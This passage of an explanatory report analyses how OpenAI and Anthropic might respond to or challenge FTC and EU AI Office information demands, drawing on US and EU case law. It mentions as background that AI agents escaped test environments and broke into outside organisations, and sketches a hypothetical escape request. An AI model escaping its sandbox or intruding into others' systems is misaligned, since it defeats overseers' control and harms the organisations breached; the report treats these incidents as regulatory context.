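The AI Office's questions are more useful for preventing another escape. It is asking whether a model can get out of its test environment, which bears directly on safety, whereas a privacy policy or an advertisement is relevant only if it misled someone. The AI Office can also send specialists to examine the companies' systems if the written answers aren't good enough. But the unit responsible had only 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and it had to read the answers to its other requests at the same time.

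The FTC has more experience of investigating companies and stronger means of questioning individuals. It also has the advantage that both developers have their headquarters, executives and most of their records in the United States. Its weakness is that in most cases of deception it can't fine a company for a first violation. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. An order that lets the FTC check safety practices for years might burden a developer of this size more than a single payment would.

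The FTC was also more open than in 2023, confirming both the investigation and the CIDs to reporters. Publicity helps investors and customers by alerting them to an official inquiry, but it also puts pressure on companies before anyone has established that they broke the law. The questions remain confidential on both sides of the Atlantic, so the public learns about them mainly from officials' speeches and anonymous sources.

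OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep their answers consistent. If the October demands cover what the companies told other governments, as the FTC's 2024 partnership orders did, the FTC could compare the replies it receives with those sent to Brussels. It could also compare both with the accounts the companies published in July and August, and a careless sentence in a blog post could become evidence that a later sworn answer was wrong.

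Companies might conclude from this that disclosing less is safer. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led to regulators' questions and a lawsuit, which a legal nonprofit filed in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit alleges that the break-in violated California's computer crime law, and OpenAI called it completely without merit. But OpenAI had little choice about disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, was investigating it, and might have traced the agents to OpenAI anyway.

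Anthropic could more easily have kept quiet, because the organisations its agents broke into hadn't noticed. The next developer to find such an intrusion in its old test records will know that Anthropic's announcement led to formal questions from two governments. Reporting duties, such as those in Article 55 and the Super Intelligence Force's instruction, are meant to remove the option of keeping quiet. To enforce them, a regulator has to learn of incidents that developers didn't report. It may need a whistleblower, a victim who noticed, or access to the test records.

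## Challenging an information demand in court

AI developers have challenged regulators' decisions in court more often than their demands for information. OpenAI challenged its fine in Italy, Clearview challenged its fine and deletion order in Britain, and X challenged its fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. No developer of large AI models appears to have asked a court to cancel a demand for information about those models.

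In the United States, a company usually can't sue to challenge an FTC civil investigative demand (CID) before the FTC asks a judge to enforce it. The company can raise its objections then. *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), an order by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, traces this rule to a 1927 Supreme Court decision. The Supreme Court reasoned that a demand doesn't harm the recipient until the agency acts on it.

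### The Morton Salt test

When the FTC does go to court, the judge applies a test from United States v. Morton Salt (1950) that favours the agency. The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and a trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and later demanded detailed reports to check that they were obeying. Two of the companies objected, but the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FTC. The Court compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion alone, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

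Under this test, a demand is valid if it meets three conditions:

- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

A court would almost certainly have upheld the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI. Despite Senator Cruz's objection, the FTC can investigate deception and data security whatever the technology. The questions were numerous but specific. Relevance is easy to show when only the company knows what its files contain. Later courts have also considered whether a demand would seriously disrupt the recipient's business, but a large developer would find such disruption hard to prove.

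A company also can't refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Oklahoma Press v. Walling (1946) that the constitutional protection against self-incrimination doesn't cover corporate records. Executives who have to testify can still decline to answer questions that might incriminate them personally. This could matter if the FTC does call top executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

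### Petitions to quash in practice

The Supreme Court expects a company to seek reasonable terms from the agency before complaining to a judge. At the FTC, that means negotiating with staff and then filing a petition to quash.

The FTC's commissioners rarely grant a petition to limit or quash a demand. An archived FTC list, *Commission Responses to Petitions to Limit or Quash Investigational Compulsory Process*, includes denials to a fuel retailer and a drug maker. In October 2005 the commissioners granted part of a petition by Ashley Industries and several others. A later FTC list includes more denials from 2016 and a petition that a bank withdrew. According to National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections*, companies seldom file because such petitions rarely succeed and are made public.

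No developer of large AI models is known to have filed a petition. The FTC's public list still had 106 entries in August 2026, two months before the agency sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The usual 20-day deadline gave those companies until about 3 November to petition.

If the FTC denies a company's petition, the company can comply or wait for the FTC to sue. The FTC sued the car dealer Leader Automotive Group after rejecting its petition, as Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025) document. But such suits are rare. The FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026) lists one case to enforce a subpoena or CID, and the FTC (2025) listed none in December 2025. Most recipients probably comply or reach a compromise, though the FTC may also drop some demands.

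The June report also lists 51 cases in which the FTC was defending itself, up from 45 in December. Many of these do not involve information demands, but a few recipients of such demands have recently found a way to sue before the FTC does.

### Media Matters and the FTC

In November 2023 Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the media, reported that X had placed corporate advertisements next to antisemitic posts and that Elon Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent Media Matters civil investigative demands (CIDs), which federal judges blocked as probable retaliation. On 20 May 2025 the FTC also sent a CID. It covered 20 categories of information, including how Media Matters evaluates news sources and everything the organisation had produced or received as evidence in its litigation with X.

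Media Matters sued in June. In August, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred the FTC from enforcing the demand. The FTC appealed, and in October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against lifting the injunction during the appeal.

Media Matters could sue before the FTC tried to enforce its demand because the demand was already harming the group. Other groups had stopped communicating with it, and its editors had held back from reporting on the FTC. If it had to wait for an enforcement case that might never come, the harm could continue indefinitely with no judge able to stop it.

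To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the FTC's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the action. At this stage the FTC disputed only the last point. The majority relied on several kinds of circumstantial evidence:

- The demand followed 18 months of lawsuits and investigations by Musk's companies and his political allies.
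- It was very broad and asked about editorial decisions.
- It didn't state what conduct the FTC was investigating or which law might apply, as the statute requires.
- Andrew Ferguson had called for investigations of "progressives" who were "fighting disinformation" shortly before he became the FTC's chair, and he later hired people who had insulted Media Matters in public.

Judge Justin Walker dissented. He pointed out that the FTC had sent 17 demands in the same investigation of advertising boycotts, and that none of the agency's decision-makers had said anything about Media Matters beforehand. His first point is a serious objection, since an agency that questions a whole industry is less likely to be punishing one critic. The majority replied that the FTC hadn't shown that the other demands were as broad. It also stressed that the facts were "presumably unique" and that Media Matters would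 face "daunting legal hurdles" at trial.

The FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters on 16 April 2026, before the case went to trial. It also withdrew similar demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two groups that rate news sites. The FTC said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). In May the FTC agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory" and argued that the FTC had wanted to avoid losing its appeal. The withdrawal left no final ruling on whether the demand was unlawful.

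Other recipients have had mixed results. In May 2026 another judge in Washington, James Boasberg, blocked demands to the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups*, 2026). But two weeks later a judge hearing a similar case wondered whether officials' hostile policy statements were enough to make a demand retaliatory (Law360, *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission et al*, 2026).

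WPATH's victory was also narrow, because the injunction protected it only from the CID. The FTC withdrew the CID and, with several states, sued the group in Texas over its public statements. Boasberg refused to stop that case. Tushnet (2026), in *DDC won't protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex*, notes that the FTC might now get the same information through discovery.

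### State demands and First Choice

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed its records, including donors' names, phone numbers and employers. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts ruled that it had suffered no injury because no court had yet ordered it to comply.

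On 29 April 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the injury began when the subpoena arrived, because the prospect of disclosure can scare donors away. The attorney general's promise to keep donors' names confidential didn't remove the injury.

The Supreme Court ruled only on whether First Choice could sue, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, and the subpoena may still turn out to be lawful. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) overstates the ruling when it reports that the justices found a likely violation of the First Amendment.

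Twenty states and the District of Columbia had warned that early lawsuits in federal court could weaken their investigations. The ruling concerns only freedom of association, but Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* suggests that other constitutional harms might also allow challenges in federal court. Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, is more cautious and expects future cases to settle how far the ruling extends.

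### What an AI developer could use

Neither Media Matters nor First Choice develops AI, and an AI developer would have trouble making the same case. If Anthropic tried to block the FTC's October 2026 demand by arguing that it was retaliation for the company's warnings about AI, it could quote Ferguson's accusation that AI companies are trying to panic the public. But the FTC could respond that the three break-ins Anthropic had announced were an obvious reason to ask about security, whatever the company's opinions. Anthropic would also have to show that the demand was suppressing its speech, for example because outside researchers had stopped sharing their findings with it.

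A developer has a better chance of challenging questions about what a chatbot may say. The judges in Media Matters treated the FTC's interest in editorial decisions as a warning sign, and a developer could argue that choosing how a model discusses politics is also an editorial decision. That argument is far from settled, and it wouldn't help with questions about stolen passwords or leaked payment details.

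First Choice would be most useful if a state demanded the names of people who had discussed a subject like abortion or a protest with ChatGPT. Users might well stop having such conversations if they expected a prosecutor to read them. The states' known questions to OpenAI are mostly about other subjects, so the case is less useful against them.

A developer could most easily borrow the argument that the FTC did not explain what it was investigating. The FTC had attached to its Media Matters demand only a general resolution authorising investigations of any violation of any law it enforces. The D.C. Circuit doubted that this satisfied the statute, although the agency's own rules treat a copy of the resolution as sufficient notice. The 2023 resolution on AI is narrower but still covers an entire technology, so a developer whose CID came with nothing more specific would have a reasonable objection.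 The objection might not achieve much, because the FTC can supply the explanation later, as it tried to do with Media Matters seven weeks after sending the demand.

### Three limits in European law

In the EU, a company can challenge a binding request from the Commission immediately. It has two months to sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Suing doesn't pause the deadline for answering the request unless the court suspends it. A company can challenge only acts with binding legal effects, and it is unclear whether the AI Office's "simple" requests of August 2026 have such effects.

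No court appears to have ruled on an information request under the AI Act. The closest precedents come from competition law, where the European Commission has similar powers. Judges would probably draw on those precedents.

In Orkem v Commission (1989), a French chemicals company objected to questions about an alleged price-fixing cartel. The Court of Justice decided that the Commission can make a company state facts and hand over documents, even if these help prove the company's guilt. But the Commission can't make the company give answers that amount to admitting a violation, because proving the violation is the Commission's job. This right is narrow, but it is more protection than American companies have at home.

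In HeidelbergCement v Commission (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request for information because the Commission had not met its duty to give reasons. The Commission had sent the cement maker a very long questionnaire but described the suspected violation only in vague and general terms. It had begun its inspections more than two years earlier, and the Court found that it should by then have been able to explain its suspicions more precisely.

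Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission (2023) concerned broad demands for internal documents. In March 2019 the Commission asked Meta for certain categories of documents and received only a handful, according to Alessi (2026), in *Overview of the Meta v. Commission Case Before the Court*. The Commission then made broader requests. In 2020 it demanded every document handled by three managers that contained certain phrases, and threatened a fine of €8 million a day. The phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023).

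Meta argued that the search terms included words so common that they would capture many irrelevant documents. The General Court rejected this argument in its first ruling on search terms in a competition case. According to Silicon Republic's *Meta loses court case over EU antitrust documents request*, the court reasoned that a few vague terms don't invalidate the precise ones. It reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically contested, so a company that attacks a long list as a whole is likely to lose.

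Meta did win some protection for its staff. The documents could include employees' medical and financial information, and in October 2020 the court's president suspended the demand for such material until the Commission set up a virtual data room. There, a limited number of Commission staff could examine sensitive documents with Meta's lawyers present before any went into the case file. In its final judgment, the court found that this procedure gave sensitive data enough protection.

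Meta appealed, and its lawyers complained that investigators were "draining an ocean to catch a fish" (Crofts, 2025, *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*). In February 2026 an advocate general, who advises the judges, recommended dismissing the appeal. Judges usually follow such advice (Foo, 2026, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands*). As of December 2026, the court does not appear to have issued a final ruling.

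### A request for every message about a safety test

Suppose a model escapes from its test environment, and the AI Office asks the developer for all internal messages about the test and answers to several questions. If the courts follow the competition cases, the developer could probably successfully challenge only parts of the request.

| Part of the request | Would it probably survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
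| Messages among the engineers who ran the test, for the month before and after | Yes | The request is limited by person, date and subject, and Orkem doesn't protect existing documents |
| Every employee's messages containing "sandbox", "escape" or "problem" | In part | The court might accept the first two words and reject "problem", if the developer contests it specifically |
| "When did a manager first learn of the escape?" | Yes | The question asks for a fact |
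| "Why did you fail in your duty to reduce the risk?" | No | Any direct answer would admit a violation |
| Messages that mention an employee's illness | Yes, with safeguards | The Commission could examine them in a data room |
| Legal advice about the test | Only advice from the company's own lawyers | EU competition law protects advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not from in-house ones |

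The second row is the hardest to predict. The Commission searched the files of three Meta managers, and a search covering thousands of employees would be much harder to justify as necessary. The Commission might have to start with the people who ran the test and widen the search if their messages pointed to others.

The whole request could still fail if the Commission explained its purpose poorly. Giving the purpose as "checking compliance with the AI Act" would be weak. Citing the escape and the duty to assess and reduce risks under Article 55 would probably be enough, especially early in an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have made this easier by publishing detailed accounts of their own incidents.

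The developer might also argue that the Act exempts tests done before a model's release. The Commission could answer that it needs the messages to find out whether the exemption applies, since the model may, for instance, have already been on sale. That seems a good enough reason to ask for them, even if the developer turns out to be right about the exemption.

### What a challenge costs

A developer that objects to a demand in public may reveal questions it wanted to keep private. Petitions to quash normally include the demand, and the FTC publishes its reply to the petition. The FTC's *In the Matter of Civil Investigative Demand to Endocrine Society* (2026), for example, discusses the society's guidelines as well as its legal objections. Lawyers suing OpenAI over a teenager's death would search a similar document about the company for hints about what its files contain.

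A company that challenges a demand in the United States faces no penalty until a judge orders it to comply, but in Europe it usually has to keep answering during the case. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*. The Commission finished one of the two investigations and fined Meta about €798 million in November 2024, while Meta's appeal over the questions was still pending. HeidelbergCement won its challenge, but only after five years, by which time the Commission had already dropped the cartel case.

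The effect of a lawsuit on relations with the regulator is harder to estimate. FTC staff have less reason to narrow a demand or extend a deadline for a company that is suing them. But cooperation doesn't guarantee a reasonable demand. NewsGuard said it had produced more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten meetings with staff before it petitioned, and the FTC still wanted more.

The possibility of a lawsuit can help a developer negotiate even if nobody files one. Greenfield and colleagues advise recipients of state demands to use First Choice as leverage in negotiations. A developer with a plausible objection to a few questions might get the regulator to drop them in exchange for prompt answers to the rest, and outsiders would never learn that it had objected.
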